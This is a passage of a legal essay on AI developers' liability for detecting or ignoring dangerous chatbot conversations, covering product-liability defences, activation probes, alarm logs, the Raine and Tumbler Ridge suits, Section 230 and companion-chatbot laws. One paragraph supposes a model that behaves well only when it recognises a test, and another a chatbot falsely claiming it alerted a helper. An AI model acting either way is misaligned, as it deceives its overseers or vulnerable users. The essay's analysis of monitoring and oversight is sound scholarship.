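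Florida, where several of the suits against OpenAI are pending, only requires the jury to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture. The student could therefore lose in Arizona on evidence that a Florida jury would be free to discount. In Texas, the plaintiff has to prove that a safer alternative design existed, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*, a guide for people who handle insurance claims. The statute also requires him to show that the design was feasible using existing or "reasonably achievable" scientific knowledge.

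New Jersey's highest court once allowed liability even if no safer design existed. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), a man dived into an above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even though he had not shown that a better lining was feasible. The legislature soon overrode the decision, and most other courts have rejected the idea. It would have let a jury decide that a chatbot was too dangerous to offer until someone invented adequate monitoring.

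### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European law has a narrower defence, often called the development-risk defence. Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exempts a company from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market, has a similar defence.

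The leading decision is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the statute. But it explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in any field, not on what the particular producer knew or what its industry usually did, but that this knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

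The court did not define "accessible". Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had contrasted a study by an American university in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* points out that digital search was at an early stage in 1997. An AI developer would now struggle to rely on the Manchurian example, because its own product can probably find and translate the article.

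European countries may also exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the 1985 directive, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may add new ones only for specific categories of product, and only if the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. A government could try to remove the defence for AI systems on that basis, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months. The defence may not matter much in practice, since an older study by Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, found that companies in Europe made fairly little use of it.

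### Finding a defect and fixing it

The European defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it doesn't protect a company that knew about a danger but had no way to remove it.

In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since at least the 1970s that transfused blood sometimes carried such an infection, but for much of the relevant period they had no test for the virus. The blood authorities argued that they could not have discovered which bags were infected. Mr Justice Burton held that this defence was unavailable once the general problem was known, even if no test could detect the virus in a particular bag.

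*Product Liability II*, on legalguide.ie, reprints much of the judgment, in which Burton discussed two foreign cases. Germany's highest civil court held a mineral water company liable for a bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack, although the company inspected its bottles in seven ways. An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result in the case of a patient who caught HIV from screened blood. The donor had been infected too recently for the test to detect the virus. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence.

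A conversation with a suicidal user resembles one of the infected bags in Burton's case. Developers already know that chatbots sometimes miss signs of suicidal intent or respond to them badly. Under Burton's reasoning, a company could not rely on the defence just because it had no probe to find the dangerous conversations among millions of harmless ones.

The company would have to argue instead that its chatbot was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect safety that no one could provide. Burton rejected that argument too, holding that a court should not consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk. Two later High Court judges disagreed with him, in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018). So in England, the lack of a workable probe may still help a company show that its product was not defective.

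Probes for deception are different because they can reveal a defect that nobody knew about. Suppose a model has learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test, and no text monitor can detect this. If researchers have published a probe that would have exposed the behaviour, the developer can't easily claim that the defect was undiscoverable, even if nobody yet knows how to train it out of the model. Progress in reading activations could therefore weaken the European defence before developers can fix the defects it reveals.

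### From a published paper to general use

A detector usually becomes available in stages. Researchers publish a method, others repeat it on different models, one company puts it into a product, and eventually most companies use something similar. A court won't find a precise point at which the technology became ready.

Knowledge of a danger can develop gradually, as it did in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a girl's teeth. A 1956 study found that this type of drug accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. Later studies found that it made teeth fluoresce, and by 1963 doctors were complaining to the manufacturer about discoloured teeth. New Jersey's highest court let a jury decide when the manufacturer should have known of the danger, and required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available earlier.

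A published paper is weak evidence that a company could have used a probe. Ausness notes that Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about four centuries before anyone had an engine light enough to power one. In *Maxted v. Pacific Car & Foundry* (1974), an injured lorry driver proposed a device to release a trailer in an emergency. His expert offered a drawing and a small model, but nobody had tested the design, so the Wyoming Supreme Court found no evidence that it was feasible.

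A plaintiff can avoid that problem more easily with a probe, because their expert can build one on the defendant's own model if the court orders access to its activations. The expert should still test the probe under realistic conditions, since Google DeepMind's linear probe failed on very long prompts.

Replication on other models makes it harder to dismiss the result as an accident of one experiment. But a method can work for one purpose long before it works for another. A company could reasonably argue that the mixed results for self-harm probes on four small models do not show that such probes would work on its customers' conversations.

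**Production use by one rival** is much stronger evidence. The majority in *Boatland* thought a plaintiff's best proof of feasibility was that the defendant or someone else was using the safer design at the time. The company then has to explain why the device would not have worked in its own product. In *Caterpillar Tractor Co. v. Beck* (1979), a front-end loader Caterpillar had made in 1964 rolled over and crushed its driver. Other firms had sold protective frames for such loaders since 1961. Caterpillar said those frames were too weak, and that it began testing its own in 1966 and fitting them in 1969. Alaska's highest court said the jury should weigh the mechanical feasibility of a safer design, its cost and any disadvantages.

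An AI company would be in a better position if it had tested the rival's method itself and kept the results than if it had to rely on other people's failed attempts. A ski lodge won *Murphy v. Chestnut Mountain Lodge* (1984) after its expert testified that he had tested several new safety devices for ski bindings and found them infeasible or ineffective. A developer would have similar evidence if it had tested a probe properly and found that it flagged one in ten harmless conversations.

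Once a detector is in general use, a company could hardly argue that the technology was not ready. It could still argue that it was too small to build a good probe or that its model was unusual. Written standards may appear before a detector reaches general use, since AI standards are emerging unusually early in the technology's life, as Hurwitz and Lu observe.

At the end of 2026, probes for cyber misuse are somewhere between use by one company and general use. Probes for suicidal intent have barely moved beyond published research.

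### Does a rival's secret detector count?

Suppose a rival had secretly been running an accurate probe for suicidal intent for a year. The probe would prove that the technology was possible, but other companies could not have copied it. Horton's secret kill switch raised the same problem, and the Texas jury was entitled to hear both that he had invented it and that nobody could buy it.

An American court would probably let the student use the rival's probe as evidence that the company he is suing could have developed one, particularly if the two companies had similar staff and data. The company would answer that it isn't careless to lack a competitor's trade secret. That answer is convincing if the rival relied on rare data or an unusual technique, but much less so if it used a published method and ordinary training examples. The student would also have to learn that the probe existed. He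 could demand documents from the rival, but it would surely fight to keep them confidential.

In Europe, knowledge that only one rival has probably isn't "accessible". Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* reports that both sides in the English blood case accepted the European court's test. Burton thought the exception for inaccessible knowledge best suited unpublished research kept inside a company's lab. A claimant would also struggle to get the rival's research, because the directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant holds.

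A developer's rival may announce that it uses a probe but not explain how. The developer then knows that somebody has made the method work, and so has a reason to investigate it. A plaintiff could reasonably start with the announcement, but would still need an expert to show that the developer could have built its own probe.

### Which date counts when a model changes?

*Bruce v. Martin-Marietta Corp.* (1976) concerned an aircraft built in 1952 that crashed in 1970. Its seats broke loose and blocked the exit, and 32 of the 40 people aboard died. Stronger seats existed by then, but a federal appeals court judged the aircraft by the standards of 1952. A developer that published a model's weights before anyone had a suitable probe could similarly argue that copies still running years later should be judged by the standards at the time of release.

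That argument is weaker for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. If the company replaces the underlying model, it has supplied a new design, and a court can judge that design by what was feasible at the time of the replacement. A small change to the chatbot's tone is harder to classify as a new design. A plaintiff can avoid the question by suing in negligence, since the company must take reasonable care each day that it runs the service.

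The European Union's directive judges a product as of the time its manufacturer's control ends, and the mere ability to supply updates counts as control. The development-risk defence refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. The wording could be clearer, but a company that could have discovered a defect in March would struggle to rely on what it knew in January. It also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release if the cause was a missing safety update within its control.

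Developers of downloadable models may dispute how far this control extends. A developer can publish a new version, so it arguably has the ability to supply updates, but it can't make anyone install them. A court might decide that the developer's control over each copy ended when the copy was downloaded.

American law imposes only limited duties after a sale. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller must warn customers about a danger it discovers later if a reasonable seller would, given how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people affected. It generally doesn't have to recall the product or add new safety equipment. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), Michigan's highest court held that the manufacturer of an industrial press had no duty to fit newer safety devices to a machine it had already sold.

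Courts have good reasons for that limit when a manufacturer would have to find and modify thousands of old machines. Those reasons hardly apply to a hosted chatbot, because the company can add a probe for every user at once. If a developer has published the model's weights, it may have to warn operators of a newly discovered danger. It could also offer them a probe, but it would have to rely on the operators to use it.

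### Can a plaintiff mention what the company did afterwards?

If the company switches on its probe two months after the student is injured, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars him from using that change to prove that the company was negligent or that its chatbot was defective. The rule is meant to keep companies from skipping safety improvements for fear that a jury will treat them as admissions of fault.

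The rule has an exception when the company disputes that a precaution was feasible. The judge may then let the jury hear that the company later took that precaution. A company that says its probe wasn't ready in June may have to explain why the probe was running in August. In *Boatland*, the jury heard that the dealer now fitted kill switches to its bass boats, and the court treated this as evidence of feasibility.

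The company could keep the evidence out by admitting that a probe was feasible and arguing only that it had good reasons not to use it. In *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), a patient died after doctors stopped his blood-thinning drug before surgery, and the hospital then changed its practice. A surgeon testified that restarting the drug while the patient waited would have been unsafe. Maryland's highest court held that he was defending a medical judgment, not claiming that the alternative was infeasible, so the jury could not hear about the change. A company that feared too many false alarms could make a similar argument, but it would have to stop claiming that the technology was not ready.

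State rules differ. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against using later safety improvements as evidence of fault does not apply to strict product liability. The families suing OpenAI in California's courts could therefore try to use such improvements to ChatGPT as evidence that its earlier design was defective.

The federal rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. If the company switched on the probe for some customers in May and the student was injured in June, he could tell the jury about the May launch. Most courts also allow evidence of changes by companies that are not being sued, so he could mention a rival's new probe. Courts often admit a defendant's investigation of an accident too, because an investigation isn't itself a safety measure. The company therefore probably could not use the rule to exclude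 its engineers' replay of his conversation.

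## Does a company that already monitors, or has seen a warning, face more liability?

A replay can show only what the company could have known. Suppose instead that the probe had been running all along and raised an alarm on the student's third night, but nobody responded. The log of that alarm would be much more damaging than a replay, because it would show what the company's own system reported before the injury.

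### What does an alarm prove?

A recorded alarm makes it hard for the company to argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the technology was not ready. It also lowers the burden in Hand's formula to the cost of reading the alarm and acting on it, because the company has already paid to build and run the probe. The probability of harm rises because the jury is now considering a user the system had flagged. In the worked example, one conversation in a million was dangerous, compared with one in thirteen of those whose alarms passed both checks and reached a human reviewer, which makes the flagged conversations almost 80,000 times as likely to be dangerous.

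An alarm isn't quite knowledge, though. Only about one in 1,100 of the probe's raw alarms in that example was real, so the company could fairly argue that it learned very little about any one user from a raw alarm. It loses that argument if a trained reviewer read the conversation and thought the danger was real. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, but a score that no employee has read doesn't fit that rule well. The student would have a stronger argument that the company *should* have known, which is enough for negligence.

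Having a monitoring system or seeing a warning usually isn't enough for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally at fault or have approved what an employee did. An alarm that nobody read would rarely meet that test, but an email showing that a senior manager decided to ignore alarms might.

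A company's own tests can prove that it knew of a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger was severely burned. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its engineers knew of improvements that cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the reduced award.

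### The Raine case

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who killed himself on 11 April 2025 at the age of 16, rely heavily on evidence of this kind. Their evidence comes from a moderation system that reads text and images, not from a probe, but a recorded warning has the same legal effect either way. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI's system scored every message and image their son sent to ChatGPT. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

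The Raines have not yet had to prove any of this. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably ask whether the system recorded those scores at the time. If someone generated the scores later by running the saved messages through the same tool, they show only what OpenAI could have known.

The family also alleges that he was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so the system may have flagged only about one message in a hundred. A company that judges messages one at a time could miss a pattern that would be obvious from the user's whole history. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had the technology to look for such patterns across entire conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed" the warning signs. The wording suggests that nobody ran this analysis on his conversations. Of the allegations in the complaint, this one is closest to the student's case, because it concerns a detector that the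 company allegedly had and did not use.

The alleged scores could also help OpenAI's defense. The last photograph the boy sent was of a noose, and according to his parents it scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI could cite that score as evidence that the tool was too unreliable to act on. The family would answer that after months of warnings, OpenAI did not need a high score for the last image. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

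OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This could be a strong argument about causation, but it weakens any claim that OpenAI was unaware of the danger, because if ChatGPT urged him to get help that often, the signs were plainly detectable.

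The Raines are suing for their own loss and on behalf of their son's estate (a survival action). The survival action matters because California generally allows punitive damages there but not in wrongful death claims. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three suits it filed in October to join the coordinated California proceedings that include the Raines' case. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for the boy's death.

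### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, employees had read the warning. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had detected her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and that it had banned the account without referring her to the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). It has also said that it considered alerting the police (The Associated Press, 2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

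The two sides disagree about how OpenAI decided not to notify the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

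People who were at the school filed 30 more suits on 2 September, newly alleging that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him overrode the safety team. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a complaint alleging that the chief executive, Sam Altman, then "ratified" the decision. The plaintiffs probably chose that word because approval by a senior manager could allow punitive damages. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part.

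Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Jurors might hear about the apology, but it would not by itself prove that the company had a legal duty to alert the police.

OpenAI disputes that it had such a duty. In September, it argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits, which by then included claims by the provincial government and the school district.

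Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, argues that OpenAI had a duty to warn like the one in *Tarasoff* because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's messages sealed, but a California judge has ordered their release (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). As of 5 December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the duty to warn.

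OpenAI's existing detector flagged the user, so a better one might have made no difference. The flag makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that violence was unforeseeable, but a foreseeable danger doesn't automatically create a duty to tell the police. The plaintiffs would also have to show that calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February. A narrower argument is that OpenAI should have noticed when a banned user came back. This concerns only how OpenAI runs its own service, so a judge could accept it without deciding when an AI company must report a customer.

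Some of the families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar claim, brought under an anti-terrorism statute by relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The social media companies they sued knew that Islamic State used their services, but the court found too little connection between the companies' conduct and the attack. The Tumbler Ridge families can at least point to one account that OpenAI had singled out. They would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly gave the shooter substantial help, and its ban on the account makes that harder.

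### Does starting to monitor create a duty to do it well?

Even when the law doesn't require a rescue, a person who starts one must carry it out with reasonable care. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that once it chose to run one, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working.

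Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant's carelessness increased the risk, or that someone relied on the protection and came to harm as a result. (The rule also covers a defendant who takes over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim.)

Both conditions limit the liability of a company that monitors badly. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man injured at an intersection sued companies that were supposed to have installed a traffic signal there. The California Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because the delay had not increased the danger. By the same reasoning, an AI company that ignores its probe's alarms leaves users no worse off than if it had no probe. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases might argue that banning the shooter's account increased the risk by moving her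 to one that nobody was watching. But she could have opened a second account anyway, so they would need evidence that the ban changed what she did.

Reliance is easier to show in *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930). The railroad had chosen to keep a watchman at a street crossing, but he failed to warn of a train in time. The train hit a truck whose passenger knew about the watchman and took his silence to mean the crossing was clear, and the railroad lost the case. Few people rely on a probe this way, because most have never heard of one, and a teacher shot by a stranger has usually not relied on anything an AI company does.

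Parents and deployers are the most likely to rely on a company's monitoring. A parent may let a teenager use a chatbot because the company promises to watch for signs of self-harm. The maker of a counselling app may decide not to build its own text monitor because the model's developer says it already checks every conversation. If the developer then neglects its monitoring, the app's users could argue that they were harmed because the app's maker relied on it. Similarly, if a chatbot falsely tells a desperate user that it has alerted a human helper, the user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

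The duty also covers only the protection the company has undertaken to provide. A company that runs a probe for cyberattacks does not thereby undertake to detect suicidal intent, so the student could not base a claim on monitoring like Google's. A company can usually stop a voluntary programme, as long as it doesn't leave people worse off than if the programme had never existed. It should tell those who may be relying on the programme before switching it off.

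Plaintiffs need this rule mainly when the chatbot's replies did not add to the danger and the company looks more like a bystander, as OpenAI says it was at Tumbler Ridge.

### Does a published safety policy count?

In April 2026, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The Tumbler Ridge victims can't have relied on that post because it appeared after the shooting. A future victim could cite it, but would still have to show that someone relied on it or that poor monitoring increased the danger.

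A company's policy can be useful evidence even when it doesn't create a duty. If the company already owes reasonable care, jurors may consider whether it followed its own rules. Courts generally don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would give companies a reason to write undemanding ones. A specific commitment, such as having trained staff review every serious alarm within an hour, is more useful to a plaintiff than a general statement that the company cares about safety, because the plaintiff can check whether the company kept it.

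### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to monitor its models if a warning could be used to prove that it knew about a risk. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic weakness of tort law as a way of governing AI. He expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. This troubles him because society depends on developers, who know their models best, to discover those risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

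The *Raine* complaint shows how lawyers can use a company's disclosures against it. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from a more realistic test, which used multi-turn conversations instead of single questions. According to the family's lawyers, an older model's success rate on one self-harm measure was 100% with single questions and 73.5% with multi-turn conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. The lawyers cited both disclosures in the amended complaint. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it would have been safer not to run the test, or at least not to publish the results.

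The worked example suggests how strong the incentive could be. Without monitoring, about 36.5 users a year would die. Suppose that the company has to pay compensation for a death 10% of the time if there was no alarm, and 20% of the time if there was one. Monitoring would prevent about 6 deaths, but about 25 of the remaining users would have died after an alarm and about 5 without one. The expected number of payments a year would be:

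Without monitoring: 36.5 × 0.10 ≈ 3.7

With monitoring: (25 × 0.20) + (5.3 × 0.10) ≈ 5.5

The company would save six lives a year and pay compensation about 50% more often. On these figures, monitoring makes it pay more often whenever an alarm raises the chance of having to pay from 10% to more than about 12.5%. But the 20% is only an assumption. A company that responds sensibly to its alarms isn't negligent just because some users die anyway, so it might pay much less often than one that ignores them.

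Developers also have other reasons to monitor their models, including keeping customers, protecting their reputations and avoiding disasters. Google, OpenAI and others have expanded their monitoring even as lawsuits against chatbot companies multiplied, so the fear of creating evidence has not stopped them. That fear may still influence less visible decisions, such as whether to test for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of.

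### Prodigy and Section 230

Internet companies faced the same problem in the 1990s. In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted messages on its financial bulletin board accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991, a federal court had treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe as a distributor because CompuServe did not review what appeared on its service.

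Prodigy published rules for its bulletin boards, screened messages for offensive words, and had "board leaders" who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, although it received about 60,000 messages a day and said it could not review them all. Moderating therefore left Prodigy in a worse legal position than a competitor that did not moderate.

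Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The committee that settled the final text wrote that one purpose was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected a service even after a victim had complained about harmful material on it. The judges feared that if notice created liability, services would avoid screening because finding more harmful material would expose them to more liability. Section 230 removed that incentive by protecting services whether or not they look for harmful material, so victims of a careless service often have no claim against it.

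AI companies probably can't count on the same protection for what their chatbots write. Section 230 covers information from *another* provider, and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model, even though a user prompts it. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the question is less settled than that suggests. No appeals court appears to have decided it, and in *Garcia*, the best-known ruling, the companies sought dismissal under the First Amendment, not Section 230.

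Users' own messages do come from someone other than the company, so a company might invoke Section 230 when a plaintiff says it should have reported a user. Two decisions by the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states suggest how a court might rule on that defence. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that a modelling website knew two men were using it to find victims and had not warned her. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because she wasn't asking the website to remove anything its users had posted. A Tumbler Ridge plaintiff could make the same argument about a company's failure to warn the police.

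In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), users of an anonymous messaging app and the family of a boy who had killed himself alleged that the app's maker broke its promise to unmask and ban people who harassed others. The court allowed the claims about the promise to proceed but held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims. A specific public promise about monitoring can therefore expose a company to a lawsuit even when Section 230 bars other claims.

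Prodigy could have avoided responsibility for its users' messages by not moderating them. An AI company has less to gain from not monitoring, because it is probably responsible for its chatbot's replies whether or not anyone at the company reads them.

### Would ignorance protect a company?

Negligence law already discourages ignorance to some extent, because defendants can be liable for dangers they would have discovered if they had been careful. In *Ortega v. Kmart*, a customer slipped on spilled milk and could not prove how long it had been on the floor. The California Supreme Court let the jury infer from the lack of any recent inspection that the milk had been there long enough for the staff to find it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts and said they had a duty to test their products. None of the manufacturers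 appeared to have tested their products' effects on the workers who used them.

An AI company that knows people in crisis use its chatbot could similarly be negligent for not checking how often the chatbot fails them. If courts made the company in the worked example pay for 20% of deaths when it hadn't monitored at all, it would expect about 7.3 payments a year without monitoring and 5.5 with it, which would give it a legal reason to switch the probe on. But proving what a company would have discovered is harder for a plaintiff than producing an alarm log, so not monitoring may still cost the company less in practice.

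Deliberate ignorance is riskier for the company. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which it described as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, and held it equivalent to knowledge. The case was about patents, but a court might reason similarly about an AI company that switched off a working probe to keep the scores out of future lawsuits. That motive might also support punitive damages. A company that had never considered a probe would not be wilfully blind.

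These rules work best for known dangers, such as suicide, and much less well for the novel risks that concern Ramakrishnan. If nobody outside a developer suspects that its model behaves differently during tests, a plaintiff can hardly say which experiment a careful developer would have run. His proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction would help a little, because a company that faced trial over the model's behaviour even without records would gain less from having none.

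### Safe harbours, protected reviews and outside regulation

Legislatures could offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. A statute might, for example, rule out punitive damages for a developer that tests its probes, responds to alarms under a written protocol and keeps the results. The student could still recover his actual losses if the company had been careless. Full immunity would encourage more monitoring but leave him without compensation. The conditions could also become outdated quickly, and companies might stop improving once they had met them.

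A different safe harbour could protect companies that report users in good faith. American banks already have this protection, so a customer generally can't sue a bank for reporting a suspicious transaction to the government. An AI company that calls the police about a user who turns out to be writing a novel might want the same protection. But such a rule would reduce the legal risk of acting on false alarms, and innocent users would bear the consequences.

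Another approach is to protect a company's internal reviews from use in court. Most American states do this for hospital committees that examine doctors' mistakes, on the theory that doctors will speak more honestly if patients' lawyers can't read the minutes. The protection doesn't normally cover the patient's own medical records. Under a similar rule for AI, the student could obtain his messages and their scores, while the engineers' later discussion stayed confidential.

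Judges have been reluctant to create such a privilege without a statute. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court refused to exempt routine safety reviews from disclosure, reasoning that companies have many reasons to carry them out even without confidentiality. Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because the protected documents may be the only proof that managers knew of a danger and ignored it. With a broad enough privilege, the jury in *Grimshaw* might never have seen Ford's crash tests.

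Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before any harm occurs. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers properly investigate and reduce their models' risks. If every developer had to run certain tests, none could gain an advantage by staying ignorant. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people who examine the safety systems are those who make money from the technology.

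Outsiders would need access to the companies' records, and companies may resist. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A regulator's findings could become evidence in private suits, which would give a company another reason to resist. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the information a regulator obtains injured people could use in their suits.

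## Do statutes and official codes already require monitoring?

No American or European statute appears to require an AI company to read its models' activations. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of foundation models before harm occurs "anemic". But some laws now require companies to detect suicidal users, and others require the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. An injured person can sue under only a few of these laws, though the rest may influence a negligence case.

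### Laws on companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. The student talked to his chatbot on four nights about his life, so his lawyers could argue that it was a companion even if the company sold it as a general assistant.

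A company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The company can't make that referral without noticing what the user has expressed, so in practice it needs some kind of detector, though the law doesn't specify which kind.

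The company would say that the student never "expressed" suicidal ideation, because he only hinted at it. His lawyers would point to another sentence, which requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". A list of phrases that nobody had tested on real conversations would hardly qualify. But that sentence is in a section on annual reports to the state, which begin in July 2027, so the company could argue that it governs how companies count cases for those reports, not how they detect them. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, later described it as requiring protocols for detecting self-harm content. This helps the student a little, but courts give such later descriptions little weight.

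SB 243 is unusual because it lets an injured person sue. Someone harmed by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The student would still have to connect the violation to his injury. The Raine family almost certainly can't use the law, because the governor signed it six months after their son died.

New York's law is more explicit about detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol "to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". An expert could argue that reasonable efforts include using a probe once an accurate one is inexpensive to run. But the student could not bring that claim under the statute itself, because private individuals have no right to sue, according to the law firm Manatt's *New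 York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*.

In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18, so it would not have covered the nineteen-year-old student. Under the enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reprints in *SB 1119* (2026), a company that "determines" that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher describes a stricter duty, writing that companies will have to alert parents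 when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

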